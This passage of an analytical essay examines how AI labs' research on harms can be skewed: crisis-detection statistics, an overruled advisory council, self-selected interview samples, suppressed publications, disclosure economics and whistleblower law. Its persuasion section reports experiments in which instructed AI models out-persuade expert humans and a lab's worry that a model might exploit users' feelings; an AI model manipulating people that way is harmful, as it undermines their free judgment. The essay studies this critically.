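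p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose the system flags 0.07% of users. If it catches half the real cases and raises no false alarms, the true share is 0.14%. If it catches half the real cases but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, the true share is 0.04%. Among 800 million users, those shares are about 1.1 million and 320,000 people. OpenAI gave neither error rate in the announcement but warned that its estimates might change materially.

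Even perfect detection would not show whether ChatGPT had caused anyone's crisis. As OpenAI pointed out, such symptoms occur in every society. To learn whether ChatGPT adds to them, researchers would need to know how often similar people have crises without it. The estimates therefore aren't evidence for or against the claim that ChatGPT drives people to psychosis.

### What the clinicians did

OpenAI said more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped with this work. They wrote model answers, rated ChatGPT's responses and gave general advice. OpenAI also says outside experts reviewed its definitions, but it published no test of whether clinicians reading the flagged conversations would agree that the users were in crisis.

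The clinicians judged more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's responses to difficult conversations. Compared with GPT-4o, the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers about severe mental health problems, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. This is useful evidence of improvement, but GPT-5 still gave 61 undesired answers about severe mental health problems for every 100 from GPT-4o.

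Clinicians reached the same verdict on a response 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. If two clinicians each call half the responses undesirable at random, they will agree 50% of the time. A common correction asks how far the observed agreement A closes the gap between chance agreement C and perfect agreement:

(A − C) / (1 − C).

If chance agreement is 50%, agreement corrected for chance is 0.42 to 0.54. But if clinicians find 80% of the responses acceptable, chance agreement rises to 68% and the corrected figure falls to 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI described the reliability as fair and did not publish a corrected figure. The disagreement doesn't cancel the improvement over GPT-4o, since the same uncertain standard applied to both models, but it makes it hard to state how many responses were safe.

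OpenAI's headline estimate was larger, with ChatGPT's responses now falling short of the company's desired behaviour 65–80% less often. For the three categories, OpenAI based that estimate on real traffic, compared GPT-5 with its August version, and measured compliance with its own guides, so the estimate isn't comparable with the clinicians' ratings. OpenAI also did not say how often responses had fallen short before. If 1.2 million people each got one response to a message about suicide, a 65% reduction in failures would leave 42,000 if the earlier failure rate was 10%, and 4,200 if it was 1%.

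The work changed what OpenAI measures. The company said it would test future models for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide, in addition to the suicide and self-harm risks it already covered. Litigation may have contributed to the change along with the clinicians' work, because the family of an American teenager who had killed himself was already suing OpenAI. By February 2026 a court had combined several mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

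### The council that could only advise

OpenAI announced an advisory group in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), two weeks before it published the crisis estimates. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names the eight original members, who came from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. OpenAI's page later listed six, omitting Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford without explanation.

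The council's job was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The members did have some influence. Before the council formally existed, several of them had helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the messages that warn parents about a teenager in distress.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, which surprised his staff, according to The Decoder. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025).

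The main account of the advisers' views is a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Its sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, said that council members had already expressed strong reservations when OpenAI told them in January that it was going ahead with erotica. The members were furious and unanimous, and warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

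The Journal's sources said that OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages was at one point mistaking about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

OpenAI kept its plan after the January meeting. In early March it postponed the launch, saying other products had priority, though the Journal's sources also mentioned internal concerns and technical problems. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely, and a spokesperson confirmed it was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026). Android Authority reported that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

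It is unclear how much the council contributed to this reversal. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) says objections from advisers helped lead to it, while Business Today mentions only employees and investors. The council's unanimous opposition in January was evidently not enough, since OpenAI kept preparing the feature for weeks afterwards.

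Researchers in OpenAI's trial with MIT needed approval from an ethics board, which had the authority to refuse, before they could ask a few thousand volunteers to talk to ChatGPT for a month. But OpenAI did not need any outside expert's approval to release erotica to its adult users.

One argument against giving the council a veto is that psychologists can estimate how many people a feature might harm, but have no special authority on how much risk adults should be free to take. Some OpenAI employees worried that banning erotica followed the same logic as past bans on gay and transgender topics. A company can reasonably decide such questions itself, but it should not cite the existence of an expert council as evidence that its decision is safe unless it also publishes what the council advised.

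Teenagers' safety remained in dispute after OpenAI shelved erotica. In October 2026, the child-safety charity Common Sense Media found that the protections OpenAI had promised in ChatGPT for Teens were not working as described, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026).

### What 80,508 interviews can support

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team studies how people use Claude and what they think of it. To reach more people than its researchers could interview themselves, Anthropic built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts interviews and passes the results to human researchers for analysis. The company first tested it on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists.

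For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk about their hopes and fears for AI. It heard from 80,508 people across 159 countries and 70 languages, and believes this was the largest qualitative study ever conducted. The most common concern was unreliable answers, raised by 26.7% of participants, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%, according to EMSNow's *What Do 81,000 AI Users Actually Worry About?*.

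If Anthropic had chosen the participants at random, a sample this large would pin down the 22.3% to within about 0.3 percentage points. But the participants chose themselves. Imagine that 20% of account holders worry about their jobs and that worried people are twice as likely to accept the invitation. The share among those interviewed will be

(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 33%,

whether Anthropic interviews 800 people or 80,000.

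People who had never used Claude or had closed their accounts received no invitation. Kirchner, in *AI Use*, points out that a sample made up only of AI users is biased. It would leave out people whom AI harmed so badly that they stopped using it, and they would be the most important people to ask about harm. Some participants may also have been reluctant to tell Claude their criticisms of it.

In Anthropic's separate survey of Americans, the most common worry was job loss, at 64%, followed by becoming unable to think for oneself, at 56%. These percentages aren't comparable with those for Claude users, because the Americans were asked which of 20 listed harms concerned them, while the Claude users answered in conversation. The order of worries also differed, which could be due to the questions or the people surveyed.

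The interviews are good evidence that certain experiences exist. If several users describe losing the habit of thinking for themselves, Anthropic has learned of a problem worth measuring and can draw on their words to write survey questions. It would need a random sample, including people who don't use Claude, to find out how common the problem is.

### Persuasion

The best evidence on whether AI can change people's minds came from outside the labs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a preprint first released in June, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford.

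In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a randomly assigned person or AI model arguing for the proposal, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated. In a second experiment, the researchers coached the best human persuaders and repeated the test.

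| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours on full pay and competed for a £1,000 prize. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people tested beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

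The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6 points. Under these conditions, the AI is unlikely to outdo a coached debater by more than 1.6 points, but labs don't sell chatbots limited in this way.

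The effect extends to behaviour. In the final experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. But every contest was in writing, and canvassers normally speak to people. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, so the results don't show that an ordinary chatbot sways people who ask it for everyday help.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that earlier AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and a lab could once have cited that record to call the risk modest. The new experiments included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so a lab that still calls the risk from written persuasion modest has to explain why the results don't apply to its product.

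At OpenAI, Phang and colleagues warned that a model, or the company that makes it, might have an incentive to exploit a user's feelings, and they built their classifiers to look for signs such as affection, loneliness and dependence. Yet *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that AI was persuasive mainly because of the amount of factual information in its answers. A chatbot that changed someone's vote by giving them many facts, without using pet names, would probably not trigger those classifiers.

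## Who decides what in-house experts may publish?

OpenAI and Google review their researchers' writing before publication. The review can catch errors and protect secrets, but it also lets a company withhold results that would hurt it. Outsiders seldom learn which of these happened. Much of what the public knows about such decisions comes from employees who resigned.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

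In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects. The report relied on four unnamed people close to the situation, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). At least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, reportedly in frustration, including Tom Cunningham, who resigned in September. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). He then joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

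Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* also recounts WIRED's report that Chatterji, the chief economist, answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who made his name in damage control for President Bill Clinton. Until late 2024, the economists belonged to AGI Readiness, a group that studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI. An executive responsible for a company's standing with governments has an obvious interest in what its economists publish, but neither eWeek nor Gizmodo describes Lehane blocking a paper.

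After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered the concerns in a message to staff. "My POV on hard subjects is not that we shouldn't talk about them," he wrote. He argued that OpenAI was more than a research institution because it put AI into the world, so people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits.

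Some of this is well documented. WIRED saw Kwon's message, and Friedlander spoke on the record. WIRED's sources relayed Cunningham's parting words. The most serious allegation, that OpenAI avoided publishing unfavourable findings, comes from unnamed people, and OpenAI denies it. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo names a study that OpenAI suppressed. A researcher can also feel pressed into advocacy even if no one has blocked a result.

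Kwon's message can be read two ways. A company that takes responsibility for job losses might publish the bad news together with a remedy, or withhold it until it has one. The sources contrasted OpenAI's reluctance to discuss job losses with its readiness to announce that AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. That finding may well be correct, but a team would have released it whether it published everything or only good news.

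### Other departures and blocked papers

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that so many people now checked the company's output from different angles that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". He had led OpenAI's policy research and then its AGI Readiness team, which the company was disbanding, according to Fortune (2024).

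Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy, and he thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits. He also left because he wanted to be less biased and have more time for his own research, and he found it hard to say which reason mattered most. He did not accuse OpenAI of hiding a finding, and he still recommended working there to most people who could. His account is good evidence that the limits were strict enough to help drive out a senior researcher who accepted them in principle, but it provides no evidence about what he would have published without them.

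Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 for a different reason, the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT, and explained her decision in The New York Times. She had spent two years there helping to guide safety policies and shape how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports that she worried ads could manipulate users by drawing on the medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs they had confided to ChatGPT. She did not object to advertising in general. Her case shows an in-house researcher taking a disagreement about users' welfare to the public as she gave up her job, but it offers little evidence about whether OpenAI blocks papers.

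The most direct allegation of blocked work comes from Brad Carson, a former university president. He told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers, unnamed technology companies, had forbidden them to publish. He compared this to working for Exxon, which in his view would never let its staff write whatever they liked about climate change. Carson has apparently seen the papers, so this is more than a rumour, but nobody can check it while the companies remain anonymous. He also chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, so he has an interest in the industry's politics.

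The companies have told Tiku or other interviewers that they want more information made public. Google's spokesperson said society needed more research and data so that decision-makers could respond to what was happening. Jack Clark of Anthropic had said in May that its research produced better data for the world even when the findings about AI were negative. Neither statement addresses Carson's allegation, which is hard to answer without knowing which firms he means.

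### Publication rules at Google

Google's control extends to the wording of papers. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters in 2020 that the company had added a review of "sensitive topics" to its usual check for things like trade secrets. On a page for research staff, Google explained that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Shortly before one study of content recommendation was due to appear, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but then qualified the request. Google declined to comment.

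Five years later, the Financial Times described tighter publishing rules at Google DeepMind, citing seven of its current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). In the summary of the report in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers needed several approvals before publishing, and certain papers had to wait six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked other papers completely, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad and some papers on weaknesses in rival systems, which might have seemed hostile. One scientist called a ban on publishing a career killer.

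DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research and had to balance this with its strategic and competitive interests. It acknowledged that its policy had changed since it merged with another Google research group in 2023.

Blocking only the comparisons that Gemini loses makes the published record one-sided, whereas a six-month delay on every paper about a subject just slows research down. If Gemini won ten out of 20 comparisons and Google released only those ten, readers would see no losses, even though every paper could be accurate. However, the scientists' complaints were about machine learning papers, and they don't show that Google has ever blocked a study of jobs or mental health.

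### What should outsiders infer from silence?

Even if every allegation here is false, a reader can't distinguish a lab that has found nothing alarming from one that has withheld an alarming result. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do.

Suppose the size of a harm is equally likely to be any value from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst plausible case). A lab has studied the harm and knows its size. The lab can publish the result or stay silent, but it can't falsify the result. It wants the public to think the harm is small, and the public knows this.

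If a lab hid every result above 0.5, the public would infer from its silence a harm between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average. A lab with a result of 0.6 would do better to publish it. But if labs published everything up to 0.75, the public would infer an average of 0.875 from silence, so a lab with a result of 0.8 would do better to publish too. The same reasoning repeats until only the worst result stays hidden, which the public can then guess. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that silence reveals bad news in this way when everyone knows the evidence exists.

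Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why the argument fails if outsiders don't know whether the lab has done a study. Let q be the probability that it has. A lab without a study has to stay silent and can't prove that it has nothing to hide, so a lab with a bad result can stay silent too and pass for one without a study. A lab that has done a study will therefore publish results below some level t and hide those above it.

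The value of t depends on what the public concludes from silence. A lab may be silent because it did no study, which has probability 1 − q and leaves an expected harm of ½. Or it may be hiding a result between t and 1, which has probability q(1 − t) and an average harm of (1 + t)/2. Weighting these averages by their probabilities gives the harm that the public should expect from a silent lab:

[(1 − q) × ½ + q(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] / [(1 − q) + q(1 − t)] = (1 − qt²) / [2(1 − qt)].

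A lab whose result is exactly t must gain nothing by switching between publishing and silence. If it publishes, the public believes the harm is t. So the expected harm after silence must equal t as well, which gives

qt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and therefore t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q.

(The equation's other solution is greater than 1, outside the possible range.) The table shows the results for different values of q. The true average harm is 0.5 in every row.

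| Chance that the lab has a study (q) | It hides results above (t) | Share of studies hidden | Chance that a silent lab is hiding a result | Average harm in published studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 49% | 5% | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 41% | 29% | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 24% | 68% | 0.38 |

If q is 0.5, a lab that has found a harm of 0.95 keeps quiet, and the public puts the harm at 0.59. A lab that has done no study gets the same estimate, although its expected harm is only 0.5, so concealment by other labs makes honest ones look more dangerous. Someone who averaged the published studies would get 0.29 and badly underestimate the danger, even though no lab had published a false number.

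The model also weakens the common defence that labs do publish unwelcome findings. With q at 0.5, even a lab that cares only about its image publishes results between 0.5 and 0.59, which are worse than people expected, because silence would look even worse. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Massenkoff and McCrory's finding that fewer young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations, but publishing a moderately unwelcome result is weak evidence that a lab would publish a devastating one.

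Real audiences and labs differ from those in the model. Many readers draw no conclusion from a study they have never heard of. If the public's estimate stays at 0.5 whenever a lab is silent, the lab can hide every result above 0.5. But an alarming result sometimes helps a lab. A forecast of enormous growth and mass unemployment, for example, may help Anthropic with investors. Hiding a result is also risky when employees can leak it. Tiku notes that over the past decade, staff at social media companies have made allegations or leaked evidence that their employers withheld research on harm to users.

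### Registering studies before the results are known

A public register can restore much of what Grossman and Milgrom described. Before collecting data, a lab would file its question, its main measure, the result that would count as alarming and its reporting deadline. Everyone would know the study exists, so missing the deadline would count against the lab. The filed plan would also make it harder for the lab to swap the main measure for a more flattering one.

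OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their plans in advance, which is the only reason readers can tell that their biology pilot left experts out. But without a registered plan and a deadline, outsiders can't tell whether the partners postponed the experts' part, dropped it or withheld its results.

Registration suits trials better than usage data. A trial needs recruits, money and often an ethics board, so many people know about it before there are any results. An economist with access to a lab's records might answer a question in an afternoon and only then decide whether to register the study. For usage data, a lab could instead commit to publishing the same measures on a fixed schedule. If OpenAI promised a quarterly report on the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, using the same method each time, a missing report would be easy to notice.

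A lab can also avoid bad news by never looking for it. A register of studies would reveal this only if the lab had promised to study a particular risk before each release. Similarly, a lab that registers only some of its studies can leave out those on risky questions. The lab therefore has to promise to register every study of a given kind, and someone outside the lab has to be able to check that it does. For dangerous subjects, the secure registers that Vaccaro and colleagues propose would let reviewers check this without making the study plans public.

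### Good reasons for withholding a study

Some findings should stay unpublished, at least for a while. Users' conversations with a chatbot may identify them even after a lab removes their names, and a biosecurity study can contain details that would help an attacker. An early analysis may also be wrong, and a false report that a chatbot drives teenagers to suicide could scare people away from a chatbot that was helping them. Internal reviewers can prevent that harm by finding the mistake before publication.

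But a lab can also use each of these reasons as an excuse for silence. In the model, a lab with a genuine reason for silence looks the same as a lab with no study. Suppose everyone knows that a study of biological risk took place but thinks there is a 10% chance that security concerns prevent the lab from reporting the result, whatever it is. The effective value of q is then 0.9 instead of 1, and a lab that is free to publish can once again hide results above 0.76.

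One way to judge a lab's reason for withholding a study is to ask whether the lab would have withheld it if the result had been reassuring. Privacy easily passes this test, because conversations are equally private whatever they reveal, but it seldom prevents a lab from publishing totals. Commercial secrecy may pass if the paper describes how a model works, but it fails if the lab objects only because its model did worse in a comparison.

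Security is more difficult because a study that finds real danger usually contains more dangerous details than one that finds none. That justifies removing the details and occasionally, as with nuclear weapons design, the conclusion too. In other cases, the lab can still report, without the details, that the model gave significant help.

Checking for errors can introduce a bias even if everyone is honest. If managers send an alarming result back for three more analyses but approve a reassuring one at once, they will catch a larger share of false alarms than of false reassurances. Some true alarms will also be published only after the model they concern has been replaced. Applying the same checks and the same deadline to both kinds of result would prevent this.

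### What whistleblower laws protect

An expert who thinks a lab is wrongly hiding a danger can try to warn people without the lab's permission. In an open letter in June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for more freedom to do so. They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems' capabilities and risks (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*). Weeks earlier, Vox had revealed that OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign one when he left.

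A similar clause became public at Google DeepMind in Britain in October 2026. Andreas Kirsch, a senior scientist who had quit over Google's military work, published part of a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it permanently forbade any criticism of the company and made no exception for whistleblowing, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Some current staff then found the same clause in their contracts, and dozens discussed it on an internal message board.

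A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, a spokesperson said that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and had dropped the restriction on former employees from new contracts. Google did not change existing contracts.

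British law already overrides such clauses in some cases. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in a worker's contract to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A disclosure is protected only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, another breach of the law, a danger to health and safety or one of a few other failings. A clause with no legal force can still keep employees quiet if they don't know it has none or don't want to test it in court. One DeepMind employee said that if the company couldn't enforce the clause, the clause must be there to intimidate people.

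California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It bans contracts and policies that stop a "covered employee" from making certain disclosures. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.

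Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The developer must update an employee who raises a concern each month on its investigation and send summaries to its officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee who wins a case under the law can recover legal fees. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but welcomes the internal channel and the duty to inform staff of their rights.

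The law can help in-house experts challenge some reassuring risk claims. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon. A virologist who assesses such risks and has good reason to think that a system card misleads readers about them could report it to the state's attorney general or to a federal authority, and the lab could not lawfully punish her for doing so.

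But SB 53 doesn't give her the right to publish her study, and it does much less for other in-house experts. An economist who measures unemployment doesn't assess critical safety incidents, and job losses don't count as a catastrophic risk no matter how many people they affect. A clinician might find that a chatbot has made thousands of users seriously ill, one at a time, but the law counts deaths and injuries only when they result from a single incident. Other laws protect employees who report crimes or breaches of regulations, but a company generally breaks no law by leaving a paper unpublished.

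## What do incentives do to honest experts?

An expert can reach a conclusion that suits a company even when no manager blocks a paper. The economist Luigi Zingales looked at whether prominent economists agreed that the typical American chief executive is paid more than they add to the company's value. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025), which Zingales co-wrote, reports that those who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely to disagree. Perhaps sitting on a board made them more sympathetic to executives, or perhaps companies invited economists who already thought that executives deserved their pay.

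Incentives can put pressure on researchers, which changes what they conclude or are willing to say. They can also change who does the research, and this selection can bias a field even if no one's opinion changes. Pressure and selection can produce identical statistics, but they call for different remedies. A written right to publish helps a researcher under pressure, but it doesn't address selection, because a researcher whom a lab hired for her sincere optimism has no suppressed paper to release.

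### What a lab can offer

Even fairly junior economists at AI labs can earn $300,000 a year or more, according to the Economist article in Hindustan Times. That is well above an early-career professor's salary. Some also receive stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. A change in the share price can change their gain by a larger percentage. If an economist can pay $500,000 for shares worth $1 million, a 10% fall in the share price cuts her gain by 20%, from $500,000 to $400,000. A single paper on unemployment is unlikely to move the price that much, but she still has a personal stake in whether customers, investors and regulators stay calm.

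Data may matter more than money to people who chose to become researchers. Conlow, who studies economists' conflicts of interest, quotes Zingales as saying that a company's private data "can make a researcher's career". She argues that academics may therefore seek favour with companies that hold such data. An in-house expert already has access to the data but would lose it by resigning, perhaps halfway through a study.

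Korinek, Jones and Imas are on leave from their universities and can go back, which should make it easier for them to quit on principle. They will also want other academics to respect their work when they return. However, a professor who hopes to keep using a lab's data afterwards has a reason to leave on good terms. Tiku points out that the company also benefits, since an academic it hires keeps some of the authority of an outside expert.

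The hope of a job can influence experts whom no lab has hired. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that just knowing technology companies are hiring can narrow what researchers study and recommend. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said that most people on the floor had "some potential idea in their mind" of working for Anthropic one day. Casper has publicly vowed never to work for a big technology company. He said a friend on Capitol Hill prompted the vow by telling him that lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation. Even so, he would accept an AI lab's money through a third party, because federal science funding has become uncertain.

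His account is one person's impression of his colleagues, and nobody appears to have measured the effect. But if he is right, comparing in-house experts with academics will understate the labs' influence, because some academics also hope to please the labs.

Incentives can also affect which questions experts ask. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, told Tiku that AI companies sometimes focus on a future in which every worker is eventually automated, and then look less closely at other harms, such as worse jobs or employers using AI as permission to restructure. A lab's economists could study full automation honestly and never study those other harms.

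### How a field can shift although nobody changes their mind

Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, and cardiologists once hoped that drugs that steadied the heartbeat would prevent attacks. They disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which took days or weeks.

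Drug companies preferred to fund the quick method. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs. Researchers with company money published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. Their method gradually became the default, even for researchers without such money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

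Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that this could have happened without any corrupt researchers. Morganroth had recommended the same method before he had industry funding. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

To show that selection alone could bias a field, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers choosing between a drug and no treatment. In the simulation, patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% with it, so the drug is harmful. The simulation then repeats four steps.

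1. Each researcher tests whichever option looks better so far. Their methods differ, so some make the drug look better than it is and others make it look worse.
2. Researchers share their results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They ignore who paid for the work.
3. A company gives extra trials to any researcher whose method flatters the drug by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points.
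4. Occasionally a researcher leaves. The newcomer learns a method from someone already in the field, most likely from someone who runs many trials.

Company money made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts reduced the likelihood further. This didn't happen when everyone used the same method, because the company then had nobody to favour.

A simpler invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose 100 researchers study a harm from AI, and half of them use a method that yields low estimates. Each writes one paper a year, so 50% of papers report low estimates. A firm now hires 20 researchers, 16 of whom use that method, and gives them enough data and assistance to write three papers each. The 20 hires write 60 papers, of which 48 report low estimates. The 80 people outside write 80 papers, of which 34 do. The share of low estimates is now

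(48 + 34) / (60 + 80) = 59%,

although nobody has changed their mind. If newcomers learn their methods from researchers in proportion to how much they publish, 59% of the next generation will use the low-estimate method too.

Low estimates appear in 80% of the firm's papers and about 43% of the others. Here the firm's money changed only where people work, but the difference looks like strong evidence that it changed their conclusions. The outside researchers also look more alarmist than the profession did before, because so many of their optimistic colleagues have left.

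The result depends on how much the hires publish. The share of low estimates would rise to 69% if each wrote ten papers, but fall to 47% if each wrote only one every two years, because the firm would have taken optimists out of the literature. A drop in publishing is realistic. The article in Hindustan Times cites a study by Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago and colleagues, which found that AI researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry produced fewer papers and more patents. But counting papers may understate a lab's influence, because news outlets may give more attention to its findings than to an academic working paper.

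Incentives shift small fields most easily. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effect on workers, told Tiku that there "isn't an endless bench" of trusted experts who know the technology deeply. The Economist estimated that the big labs had hired a few dozen economists by mid-2026. They are a tiny share of all economists but could be a large share of those who specialise in advanced AI.

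However, AI labs' hiring does not necessarily favour experts who give low estimates of harm. A drug company wants evidence that its drug works, but the economists whom AI labs hire may take large job losses more seriously than other economists do. Similarly, people who choose to work in biosecurity probably worry about biological weapons more than most biologists do. The model shows that hiring can tilt a field, but determining the direction requires comparing what the hires published before they joined with the work of experts the labs passed over.

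Holman and Bruner's simulated researchers also accept each other's results without questioning whether the methods are biased. Real researchers do argue about methods, and several cardiologists with industry funding helped lead the trial that showed the drugs were harmful.

Independent funding can make the problem worse. Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their simulation that supported the most productive researchers, and it gave much of its money to people whom the company had made productive. In the invented example, suppose the 20 hires go back to their universities and a public funder can pay for 60 more papers. If it chooses the most prolific applicants, those 20 will get all the funding, and the share of low estimates will reach 65%. If it ignores papers written at the firm and picks researchers at random, the share will be about 56%. In the simulation, public money helped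 when the funder ignored company-funded work. Holman and Bruner admit that such a policy might be unpopular because it disregards research that may be good.

### Evidence from medicine and central banks

Medical researchers have studied for decades how funding affects findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.

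The Cochrane review found little evidence about harms, which are the subject of reassuring risk claims. Only four papers compared results on harms, and Cochrane rated their evidence as very low in quality. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable harms results, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Cochrane calls the harms results "similar", but the data are also consistent with a much larger effect than the one for benefits.

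Careless methods do not explain the funding effect. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on the usual measures of quality, such as random assignment and keeping track of patients, and did better at blinding, which keeps people unaware of who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Lundh and colleagues infer that standard checks for bias miss something. A lab could similarly run a properly blinded uplift study and then interpret the results too generously. Interpretation was also what the labs explained least well in their 2025 reports on weapons risk.

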